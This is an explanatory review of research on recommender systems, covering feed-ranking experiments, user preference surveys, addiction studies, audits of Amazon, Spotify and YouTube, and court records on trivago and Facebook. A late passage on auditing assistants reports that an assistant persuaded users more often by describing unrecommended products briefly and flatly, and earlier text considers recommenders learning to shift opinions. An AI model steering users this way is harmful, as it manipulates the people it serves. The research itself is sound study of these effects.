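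Even a very large experiment that randomises individual users would miss effects that reach everyone on the platform. Suppose hostile posts would make up 10% of what people see if no feed rewarded hostility. Politicians and journalists learn that anger gets attention, which raises the share to 20% even in chronological feeds, and the algorithm's selection raises it to 25% in algorithmic feeds. The experiment compares 20% with 25%, so it can detect the effect of the five-point difference but not of the ten-point rise that both groups share.

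Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking across a whole platform would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because users would pass on less hostile content and creators would have less reason to produce it. This is plausible but untested, and creators might instead find new ways to provoke people that the ranking doesn't detect. Researchers could test this by changing the ranking for entire regions or communities, though few outside the platforms could run such an experiment.

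### Whether the recommender sought the change

X's algorithm changed some people's opinions in 2023, but this doesn't show that anyone designed it to do so, or that it learned to. Walter Quattrociocchi, an expert who commented on the X study, suggests that the shift may be a by-product of competition for attention. On this view, the algorithm promotes posts that get strong reactions, and in that period more of those posts happened to be conservative. Consistent with this, posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

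Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and endorsed Trump in 2024. However, they also cite earlier research that found the algorithm favouring right-wing content well before he took over. To test whether engagement explains this, researchers could compare conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, that would be evidence of a political tilt in the ranking beyond the effect of engagement, but not of an attempt to change anyone's mind.

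A recommender with no political aim could also learn to shift users' opinions because doing so earns more clicks later, as some do in simulations. To show this on a real platform, researchers would have to find that people whose opinions shifted became more valuable to the platform, and that the system chose posts because of that later gain. None of these experiments tested for both.

Some of their results suggest that the systems are less capable than this. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a system that maximises engagement would gain little by favouring hostile ones. Stray and colleagues found that their alternative feeds increased the time people spent on X by about 20 seconds a day. X may not be trying to maximise time on desktop computers, but if it is, its algorithm missed a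 gain that outsiders achieved with a browser extension. That makes it less likely that the algorithm had learned to increase time on X by changing people's politics.

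## What users say about their own choices

Researchers can't tell from viewing data alone whether someone valued a video or gave in to autoplay. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made people's feeds less toxic and their daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%. People may have valued the milder feed less, or toxic posts may have kept them there longer than they wanted to stay. According to Northwestern University, the researchers who ran the Bluesky experiment surveyed participants every week, so they could tell that participants still enjoyed a less toxic feed.

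Economists usually trust what people choose (revealed preference) over what they say they want (stated preference). In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) mention two reasons for this. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and the survey itself may influence them. But if a recommender gets clicks by targeting mental shortcuts, the clicks are also unreliable. Users' own judgment then helps show whether a click was a fair trade or a successful nudge.

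### Four ways to ask

Researchers can ask users about a whole session, a typical week, a single post or an amount of money, and each question is likely to bias the answers in its own way.

| Measure | Typical question | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Did you stay longer than you intended? | Guilt or a bad mood can colour the answer, and the plan may have been too strict |
| Ideal use | How much would you have liked to use it? | Wishing costs nothing, and people may forget to consider what they would do instead |
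| Item rating | Do you want to see posts like this one? | People may approve of whatever flatters their side, and the question misses the effect of a long session |
| Willingness to pay | How much would you pay for a time limit, or accept to quit? | The answer depends on income, on what friends do and on how well people predict their own behaviour |

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report answers to the first two kinds of question from about 1,900 American adults. More than a third said they often or always used their phones for longer than they intended. About 40% said they would ideally have cut their phone use over the past three weeks by more than a fifth, while 42% would have changed nothing. Many people are therefore dissatisfied with how much they use their phones, but many others are not, so the same feed may suit some users and frustrate others.

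### Posts people engage with and posts they want

Milli and colleagues used item ratings to compare two feeds. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the site's engagement ranking chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked users about each tweet's tone, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

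The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers want such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
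| Readers want such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than those in an unranked feed, but the ranking did worse with political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so measuring time spent would not have revealed this dissatisfaction. People rated their political opponents right after reading a tweet, and such reactions may fade quickly. Guess and colleagues found no lasting change in polarisation on Facebook or Instagram.

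Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected for that person. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed and made readers happier. But almost all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the readers' own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from that side.

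Suppose a feed contains six hostile tweets, three against each party. If a Democrat rejects the three against Democrats and keeps the three against Republicans, she sees half as much hostility, but all of it is aimed at her opponents. A modified version, which broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, greatly reduced the attacks without showing people more tweets from their own side.

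Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may be more likely to express political loyalty than racial or religious preference even when they stop to think. The small pool of tweets may also have produced the drawback, since engagement ranking had selected about half of them. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

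Another way to judge a feed is to compare it with the user's general values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X with the values, such as caring or tradition, that a language model detected in the posts in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts by accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted from those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

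Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the content they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats it went slightly against their values. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only about 7% of engagement. They call for an experiment to test the explanation directly.

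The team has also built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warned that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes (Stanford University, 2026), which is similar to the drawback that Milli and colleagues found.

### Separating habit from self-control

People who use an app more than they would like may have a habit, a self-control problem or both. A habit means that using the app today increases use later, while a self-control problem means that a person intends to use it less but doesn't follow through. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) separated the two with an experiment on about 2,000 American adults whose phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

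In one part, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. After the payments stop, someone with a habit should keep using the apps less for a while, but someone with only a self-control problem should return to her old level. In another part, people could set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Someone with only a habit doesn't need a limit, because she already uses the apps as much as she intends to.

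Paying people to use the apps less reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and six weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. When people were offered a tool to limit their own use, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

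Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the reduction that limits produced. One likely reason is that people don't fully recognise their self-control problems, so they set limits that are too loose. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps. The estimate was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

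The experiment didn't change anyone's feed, and the recorded time included web browsing and contact with friends, so the 31% doesn't measure how much use recommenders cause. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, though adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. They collected the data in 2020, before short videos had spread to most platforms, so the figure could be quite different now.

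Habit counts as a preference shift if past use makes the next session worth more to the user, since that is a lasting change in what she wants. The payment experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. When a participant has used an app less for three weeks, the recommender has less recent data about her and her friends may have stopped messaging her, so the app may be less useful to her even if her tastes haven't changed. A habit also need not be harmful. Someone who has spent months finding good cookery channels gets more from YouTube than a newcomer does. Allcott and colleagues argue that habit harms users when it combines with poor self-control, because each hour of unwanted use then leads to more.

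### Staying because everyone else stays

People can overuse a platform and still gain from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks. They also cite estimates that a single platform can give Americans $50 billion to more than $300 billion in consumer surplus a year.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that the usual measures of surplus can mislead because they take other people's use as given. A student who quits TikTok alone may miss the jokes and plans that her friends share there. Suppose that, compared with a world without TikTok, she is $5 worse off when everyone uses it and $45 worse off when everyone but her does. She would need $40 to leave on her own, so the usual measure counts TikTok as worth $40 to her. Yet she would pay up to $5 for everyone, including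 herself, to leave.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with college students, using real incentives. By the usual measure, both platforms benefited the students, but the net benefit was negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users. Many active users would have preferred that the platforms not exist.

Whether such a user has made a good trade depends on what we compare it with, as it did with the three videos. She is better off staying than being the only one to leave, but worse off than if the platform didn't exist. A chronological feed could trap people in the same way if all their friends used it, so this doesn't show that the ranking causes the problem. College students may also depend on these platforms more than older adults do.

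### Users who train the recommender

Clicks are harder to interpret when users click to influence later recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and used it to test whether people do this (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Half of the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the rest believed the study was about the general population's tastes.

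Participants listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and others got no explanation. The group told about likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for the group told about listening time, although the songs were chosen at random for both.

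People may have just followed what sounded like an instruction. But the group that read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than the group with no explanation, even though its instructions didn't mention the buttons. People who expected recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped more songs within five seconds and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment in the session to teach the player their tastes.

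Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the explanation mattered more to people who expected recommendations, as it should have if people adapt to get better ones. They suggest that people who use real services may adapt out of habit, even when they have nothing to gain.

In a follow-up survey, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour on the services they normally use. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied considerably between attempts. Some people avoided clicking "like" on songs they enjoyed in case the service filled their feed with similar ones. One participant hated a song but gave it a thumbs-up because it was by a favourite band. Others opened links in private browsing mode or kept several accounts.

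In these cases, revealed preference is wrong about the current item, because the recommender records no like for a song the user enjoyed and a like for one she hated. Cen and colleagues point out that a company can also misread its tests, because likes may rise under a new algorithm when dissatisfied users are trying to correct it. The thumbs-up for the hated song was still a good guide to what the listener wanted next. It is not yet known whether such efforts improve people's recommendations.

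### The dispute over addiction

The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but doesn't include social media addiction. Researchers disagree about how to define social media addiction. Allcott and colleagues use an economic definition that requires both habit formation and self-control problems, and their experiment is good evidence that many people are addicted to some degree by that definition.

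The definition of addiction may be too broad. In the same survey, people also reported self-control problems with exercise, diet and saving for retirement, and few would call a failure to save an addiction. The survey's warning signs are broad as well. Some 84% of participants often or always had at least one sign of "moderate" addiction, but the most common sign was checking the phone on waking, which people may do just to turn off an alarm. Fewer, 41%, had at least one sign of severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down.

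Clinical definitions also require that people continue despite harm, and the average effects are small. Paying people to use the apps less raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. A four-week break from Facebook in an earlier experiment produced a gain of the same size. The payments did not significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. People also cut their use by more than a third for $2.50 an hour, which suggests that many of them can stop when they have a modest reason to, though smokers also cut down when cigarettes cost more.

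People who consider the problem serious can reply that averages hide the heaviest users, and that a few weeks may be too short to reveal the benefits of a lasting change. Allcott and colleagues add that teenagers, whom they didn't study, may have less self-control. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing their platforms, but that finding doesn't resolve the medical question. On this evidence, "addiction" describes a minority of adults much better than it describes the typical user.

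Allcott and colleagues propose a more useful test for individual features. People choosing in advance would want more of a feature that is merely engaging but would restrict an addictive one, even though both increase viewing time. A platform could test autoplay by asking a random group of users each evening whether they want it turned on the next day. Schaffner's Netflix viewers disagreed about autoplay, so their answers would probably vary.

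### How much weight stated preferences deserve

Suppose someone says in a survey that she wants documentaries but watches comedies every evening. Her answer may describe the person she would like to be rather than what would do her good after a long day at work. A platform that showed her only documentaries would be paternalistic, because it would override what she chooses every night on the basis of one survey answer. Models in which the deliberate self is always right exclude the possibility that her survey answer is the worse guide to what is good for her.

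Surveys can also influence the preferences they record. Allcott and colleagues guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal use, and they expect that offering the tool without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. The 89% who set limits had therefore received something like a nudge towards the use they said they wanted. Most phones already include such tools, but people rarely use them. The researchers think this is partly because the tools are hidden in menus, though some people may not want them.

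The amount people would pay for limits is some evidence that their wish for them is more than an empty aspiration, because they would have to give up money to get them. This supports offering limits to those who want them, but not imposing the same limit on the 42% who wanted no change.

Platforms can also give stated preferences some weight without relying on them entirely. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can help retain users. But if users learn that their answers affect the ranking, they may start to answer strategically, as some already do when they click.

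Designers of limits also have to decide how firmly to hold people to an earlier decision. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants to limits they could extend immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. A short wait may be enough if temptation fades quickly, and it still lets people back in when they have a good reason. Researchers don't yet know how long the wait should be. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let users override a limit immediately.

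## Audits and observational studies of deployed recommenders

Outside researchers can rarely change what a company shows its users, and they seldom see its logs. They can record what a live recommender displays and what people do afterwards, but they must then work out what people would have done without it. Counting clicks on recommendations doesn't measure this. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains that such counts attribute roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue to recommenders, which is probably too much. Someone looking for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat, but she might otherwise have searched for a hat and reached the same page.

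Researchers have four main ways to get closer to an answer.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping: a program collects search results or rankings | Whether some kinds of item rank higher, across many products and countries | What individual users see and do |
| Donated data: volunteers share records of their browsing | What real people see and click, including personalised results | What they would have done with other recommendations |
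| Test accounts: automated accounts watch or click by a fixed rule | How recommendations respond to a given history | How a person would choose among them |
| Comparison of promoted items with similar unpromoted ones | How much promotion changes sales or listening | Whether the items differ in ways researchers can't see |

### How much a playlist changes what people hear

Spotify employees choose the songs for Today's Top Hits, a playlist that had 18.5 million followers in December 2017. They try songs on smaller playlists first and promote the ones that do well, so comparing songs on the list with other songs would exaggerate its effect. *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020) instead measures the sudden change in a song's daily streams when a playlist adds or drops it. The paper estimates that a place on Today's Top Hits adds almost 20 million streams, nearly a quarter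 of the average total for songs that make the list.

Software fills the Global Top 50 with the previous day's most-streamed songs, so Aguiar and Waldfogel compared songs just inside the top 50 with songs just outside it. They found that being on the list adds about 3 million streams. New Music Friday presents 50 new songs in each country every week. These songs have no earlier streams to compare, but the same song often ranks differently in different countries, so the researchers used those differences to estimate the effect of position. They found that first place on the American list adds about 14 million streams.

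Growing popularity can't easily explain the jumps. A song that was catching on anyway would usually gain listeners gradually, and it wouldn't suddenly lose them on the day Spotify removed it from a playlist. But other playlists can add a song at about the same time, so they may cause part of a jump.

The extra streams don't show whether listeners benefited, because a playlist both introduces people to songs and plays them automatically.

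### Amazon's own brands

A platform could use its influence to favour its own products, a practice known as self-preferencing. To test whether Amazon does this, *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) recruited 184 frequent shoppers and used browser extensions to record the results of 3,019 searches. A product's position affected whether shoppers saw it, because they didn't go past the first page in 72% of searches and saw only about half of the products on a full page.

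Within the same search, Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than other products on average. They tended to be cheaper and to have more reviews, which would explain some of this advantage. After the researchers adjusted for price, reviews, delivery, stock and how well the product's title matched the search, the advantage fell to 3.8 places. Sponsored products, whose sellers pay for promotion, ranked 6.6 places higher than similar unsponsored ones. Amazon's brands got more than half the advantage that advertisers pay for, though the share was closer to 30% in some versions of the analysis.

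Other studies differ on the size of the advantage. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, used over 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites and, after adjusting only for basic characteristics, found that Amazon's products ranked 24 places higher. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, compared Amazon Basics with other sellers' private-label products and found almost no self-preferencing once they accounted for everything that could legitimately affect a ranking.

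Part of the disagreement may come from differing views of what counts as a legitimate reason to rank a product higher. Suppose Amazon's products rank higher because they arrive sooner from its own warehouses. A researcher who adjusts for delivery speed will find no favouritism, while one who doesn't will count the whole advantage as favouritism.

Amazon also knows how often people click on and buy each product, which Farronato and colleagues couldn't observe. If shoppers like Amazon's brands more than their prices and reviews suggest, a higher rank may simply reflect demand. In September 2023, the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act, which forbids such companies to favour their own products in rankings. Waldfogel found that Amazon's brands then dropped by about 10 places, while their prices didn't change relative to other products. This drop makes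 demand less convincing as a full explanation for their earlier rank.

Shoppers' tastes probably didn't change that quickly, so at least part of the earlier advantage was within Amazon's control. But Amazon may have ranked its products lower than demand justified in order to avoid trouble with regulators, so the drop doesn't show that the old ranking was unfair.

### Separating bias from quality

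Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, compare two tests for favouritism. The first, which Farronato and colleagues used, checks whether a platform's own products rank higher than others with the same visible characteristics. The second, an outcome-based test, compares the sales of products that the platform ranked equally.

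If a platform ranks books by expected sales, books in fifth place should sell about equally well at the same price, whoever published them. Amazon has probably ranked its own books too high if they sell 50 copies on average in fifth place and other publishers' books sell 100. Researchers can run this test without knowing why people like a book, because its sales already reflect those reasons.

Reimers and Waldfogel tried both tests on simulated markets where the platform knew more about demand than the researchers did. The outcome-based test correctly identified the direction of bias, or its absence, in 98% of cases, compared with 78% for the test of visible characteristics. When there was no bias, the latter was right only 13% of the time. However, the simulations suit the outcome-based test because their unbiased platforms rank products by expected sales, as the test assumes.

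The two tests also gave different answers on data from real services.

| Group of products | By visible characteristics | By outcomes at the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's books in its Kindle Daily Deals | 5 places too high | 43 places too high |
| Chain hotels on Expedia | Less than 1 place too low | About 2 places too low |
| Major-label songs on Spotify's New Music Friday | About 1 place too high | About 4 places too low |

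The Kindle page promotes about 50 ebooks a day, so a bias of 43 places would mean that nearly all of Amazon's books belong at the bottom. At the same rank and price, Amazon's books sold only half as many copies as other publishers' books. But Reimers and Waldfogel had to infer sales from the books' positions in sales charts. Almost all of Amazon's books are also available through its subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, and the data may not accurately distinguish borrowed books from sold ones. Some borrowing may therefore be missing, in which case Amazon's books are more popular than they look and the bias is smaller.

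The tests give opposite results on which record labels Spotify favoured. The major record companies owned shares in Spotify, so critics suspected it of favouring them. Their songs did rank slightly higher than independent songs with similar characteristics. But at the same rank, they got 44% more streams than independent songs, which by the outcome-based test means that Spotify was favouring independent labels.

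Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, in *Platform Power Struggle*, report that independent labels' share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. They say this helps explain a reported fall in the major labels' share of Spotify's royalties. Commercial self-interest could therefore have led Spotify to promote independent music. But its staff may also have wanted to introduce listeners to unfamiliar artists, while the major labels' songs could rely on advertising elsewhere. A playlist made for discovery could fail the outcome-based test and still serve its listeners well.

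Haupt (2026), in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, argues that outcome-based tests make the right comparison where researchers can estimate the effect of rankings. These tests check whether a platform would give its own product the same position as a third-party product that consumers want equally. But if Amazon preselected its own batteries whenever someone bought a torch, the extra sales would make a high search rank for those batteries look deserved.

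### When a favoured ranking costs users

Favouring a product can hurt a rival seller without hurting the buyer. Suppose Amazon and another seller offer equally good packs of batteries at the same price. If Amazon moves its own pack from sixth place to second, the other seller may lose a sale, but the shopper gets batteries that are just as good. If Amazon's pack is cheaper, she may gain. But she loses if the change pushes something she would have preferred so far down the page that she never sees it.

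Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon's brands were about 30% cheaper than similar products, and say their results don't necessarily mean that Amazon's rankings hurt consumers. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that bias in the ranking of Kindle deals reduces consumer surplus by 3.3% and revenue by 5.3%. They describe these figures more as illustrations of the method than as facts about Amazon. The estimates also hold prices fixed, so they leave out any later harm if other publishers stop competing and any gain if those publishers cut their prices.

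### Whether tastes narrow over time

Filter bubbles could form around tastes as well as political views. Nguyen (2014) describes an early test on MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota. The researchers divided each user's history into blocks of ten ratings. They excluded the first 15 ratings and the following three months because people might still have been rating films they had seen before joining.

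Over time, the films that MovieLens recommended and the films that people rated both became more alike. But this happened less for people who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks than for people who never took any.

Users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations. People with broad interests may be more willing to try what a site suggests, so the comparison can't rule out that those interests, rather than the recommender, explain the difference. It also leaves out everyone who followed recommendations only occasionally.

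*Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* uses simulated users to offer an explanation of the MovieLens result. Each simulated user chooses increasingly similar items even without recommendations. A recommender reduces this narrowing but makes different users' choices more alike. In the Spotify podcast experiment, by contrast, personalised recommendations narrowed each user's choices and made different users' choices less alike. The results may differ because the experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular podcasts, while the simulation compared recommendations with none.

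### How hard it is to leave a category

Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, asked how much effort a user needs before a recommender detects that her tastes have changed. They call this effort the barrier to exit from a category. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied the idea to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

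Rystrøm measures a reader's interest in a category by adding up the reader's ratings of its books, giving more weight to books that fit the category best. A reader leaves the category when her interest falls from unusually high to unusually low by her own recent standards. The barrier to exit is the sum of her interest scores in between. Suppose a reader's score for thrillers starts unusually high at 12, passes through 8, 7 and 5, and ends unusually low at 1. Her barrier is 8 + 7 + 5 = 20. If her score had gone from 12 to 8 to 1, her barrier would have been 8.

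The barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the twenty years. But the ratings don't show what Amazon recommended. Readers may have started to leave genres more gradually for their own reasons, for example because a growing catalogue offered them more long series to finish. Rystrøm's data can't rule this out, and he says he found no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

Another limitation is that Rystrøm could calculate the measure for only about 50,000 of roughly 15 million users, because it requires many ratings and a particular kind of change. Someone who goes straight from loving thrillers to avoiding them has no scores in between, so the measure excludes the people who leave a genre most easily.

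### Test accounts that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) observed recommendations directly in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They created automated accounts that replayed the viewing histories of real people from a panel of Americans.

In one YouTube experiment, accounts played either 30 or 120 videos from the history of a heavy viewer of far-right videos, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate content. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, regardless of how many videos the account had played before the switch. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed some far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

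In another experiment, the researchers tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own taste. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random sidebar video, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

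On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. Another experiment with viewers of far-left content gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

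This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube steadily led passive viewers towards extremes in early 2023. It is weaker evidence about YouTube before 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. The study also used only desktop histories, scored channels instead of individual videos, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

A deeper problem is that the accounts copied the histories of people who were already using YouTube's recommendations. Suppose half of the videos YouTube recommends to a viewer are far-right, and she mostly picks those, so they make up 8 of every 10 videos she watches. An account that follows recommendations at random watches 5 in 10, so by this comparison the recommender moderates her viewing. But if she had used YouTube without recommendations, only 3 in 10 of the videos she watched might have been far-right.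 The experiment can't rule this out because it has no data on what she would watch without the recommender. Experiments that randomly change real people's feeds can come closer to showing how recommendations affect what people watch.

### Short videos and assistants

Short-video feeds play each clip automatically, so auditors can't signal a test account's tastes by choosing from a list. They have to imitate how long a person watches each clip before swiping. Auditors could give two accounts the same history and then linger on dieting videos, say, with only one of them. The difference between the accounts' next feeds would show how strongly the recommender responds to viewing time, but not whether a real person would have lingered or been glad to see more.

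To audit an assistant's product recommendations, researchers could ask it to compare two products, then repeat the request with the brand names swapped. They would need to run both versions many times, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. If it favours whichever product carries a particular name, the brand affects its advice. The test wouldn't show whether the company running the assistant had instructed it to favour that brand or the model had learned the preference from its training data.

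An audit that only counts recommendations could also miss some of the steering. In Salvi and colleagues' experiments, persuasion succeeded more often when the assistant described the other books briefly and flatly. An audit would therefore have to compare how an assistant describes the products it doesn't recommend and check those descriptions against the facts.

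## Company records, court cases and regulation

Researchers who audited Amazon had to guess why its brands ranked so high, because they couldn't see the ranking formula or the sales figures behind it. Courts can make a company hand over such records, and employees sometimes leak them. The records can show what a company set its recommender to maximise and what its staff knew about the results. The records are rarely complete, because lawyers and leakers pick the documents that support their case.

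### The price in large green type

Trivago, a hotel price comparison site, told Australian television viewers that they could easily "find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, its website showed one booking site's offer in large green type with space around it. Three more offers appeared beside it in smaller type, and a "More Deals" button opened the rest. Booking sites paid trivago for each click on their offers, and each site chose how much to bid.

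The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's consumer regulator, sued trivago in 2018. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), trivago's software dropped any offer whose payment per click fell below a minimum. It scored the others mainly on the room price and the payment per click, and showed the highest-scoring offer in green type.

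Experts for both sides examined trivago's data for four cities on three dates. In 66.8% of listings, the green offer was more expensive than the cheapest one. The green offer cost at most 1% more than the cheapest in 63.1% of listings, but over 10% more in about 11%. When the green offer wasn't the cheapest, trivago earned more per click from it than from the cheapest offer in 95.9% of cases. These figures include offers that the software had dropped, so some of the cheaper prices never appeared on the page.

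The experts disagreed about which factor mattered most. The ACCC's expert trained a model to predict the winning offers from the records. Payment per click had a relative importance of 53% to 59% in its predictions, and price had 1% or less. Trivago's expert instead changed the prices and payments and recalculated the scores. By his method, price had an importance of 46% to 60%, and payment had 34% to 45%.

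Both results can be correct. Suppose three sites offer the same room for $200, $201 and $240. The $240 site has little chance because of its price, and payment per click decides between the other two. Most serious contenders had similar prices, so price did little to predict the winner, although a site that raised its price would have lost. The judge didn't choose between the methods, concluding that they addressed different questions. Outside auditors can usually attempt only the first method, because the second requires the formula.

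Trivago's expert also argued that the payments carried useful information. A site whose offer includes free cancellation may turn more clicks into bookings, so it can afford to bid more. In 85 listings where the green offer was more expensive than the cheapest one shown, he found that it tended to include better extras. The judge rejected the inference because neither expert could see how booking sites set their bids. Trivago's expert also didn't put a value on the extras, so his comparison couldn't show that they were worth the higher price.

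### What the ranking earned and cost

The Federal Court of Australia set Trivago's penalty in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). From December 2016 to September 2019, people clicked on offers about 111 million times, and 93% of those clicks went to the offer shown in green. About 57 million clicks went to a green offer that wasn't the cheapest. The two sides estimated that travellers paid A$37 million more than the cheapest offers would have cost, or about A$30 million after cancellations. About 3% of clicks led to a booking. If that rate held for the green offers that weren't the cheapest, travellers paid a little over A$20 extra per booking before cancellations.

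Trivago earned about A$1.71 for each click on these more expensive offers. It would have earned at most A$0.72 if the same people had clicked on the cheapest offer. Over the whole period, the difference was at least A$53 million.

Trivago replied that its profit margin was only 3.25%, so it kept only about A$1.7 million of that sum. The judge answered that trivago spent roughly three quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the site, so the revenue itself was largely a benefit. The ACCC asked for a penalty of at least A$90 million, trivago proposed up to A$15 million, and the judge imposed A$44.7 million. Trivago had already appealed unsuccessfully against the finding that it broke the law, according to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*.

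In Burr and colleagues' terms, the court punished deception. Trivago dropped the words "best price" from its slogan and added explanatory text during the period, but the judge held that the green offer still implied that it was the cheapest or otherwise the most attractive. A layout can therefore mislead people without any false words, so some apparent nudges are in fact deception. The court also banned trivago for five years from presenting an offer as the best when it isn't, but not from taking payment into account.

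The judge found that trivago had designed its algorithm intentionally "in the sense of not accidental", but he doubted that the evidence could prove the ACCC's claims about the company's state of mind. The records showed the formula but did not establish what the managers thought it would do to customers.

### What Facebook's staff wrote to each other

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that friends and family would discuss. He presented the change as good for people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. Facebook's best-known records come from Frances Haugen, a former product manager, who leaked internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper published its account in September 2021.

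According to the newspaper, Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty, before adjusting for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, a post with 60 likes would score 60, while one with 10 likes and four substantial comments would score 130, even if all four were insults.

Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage because it spread. One European party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. An experiment on individual users would miss such a shift. But this is one party's estimate of its own posts, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents.

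The documents also show how the company responded to the warnings. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that its software predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for some political and health posts, but according to a 2020 memo, Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the change if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", a measure that was meant to improve well-being but had become a target to protect. That same year, Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The *Washington Post* reported that Facebook's data scientists then saw less misinformation and no drop in people's activity.

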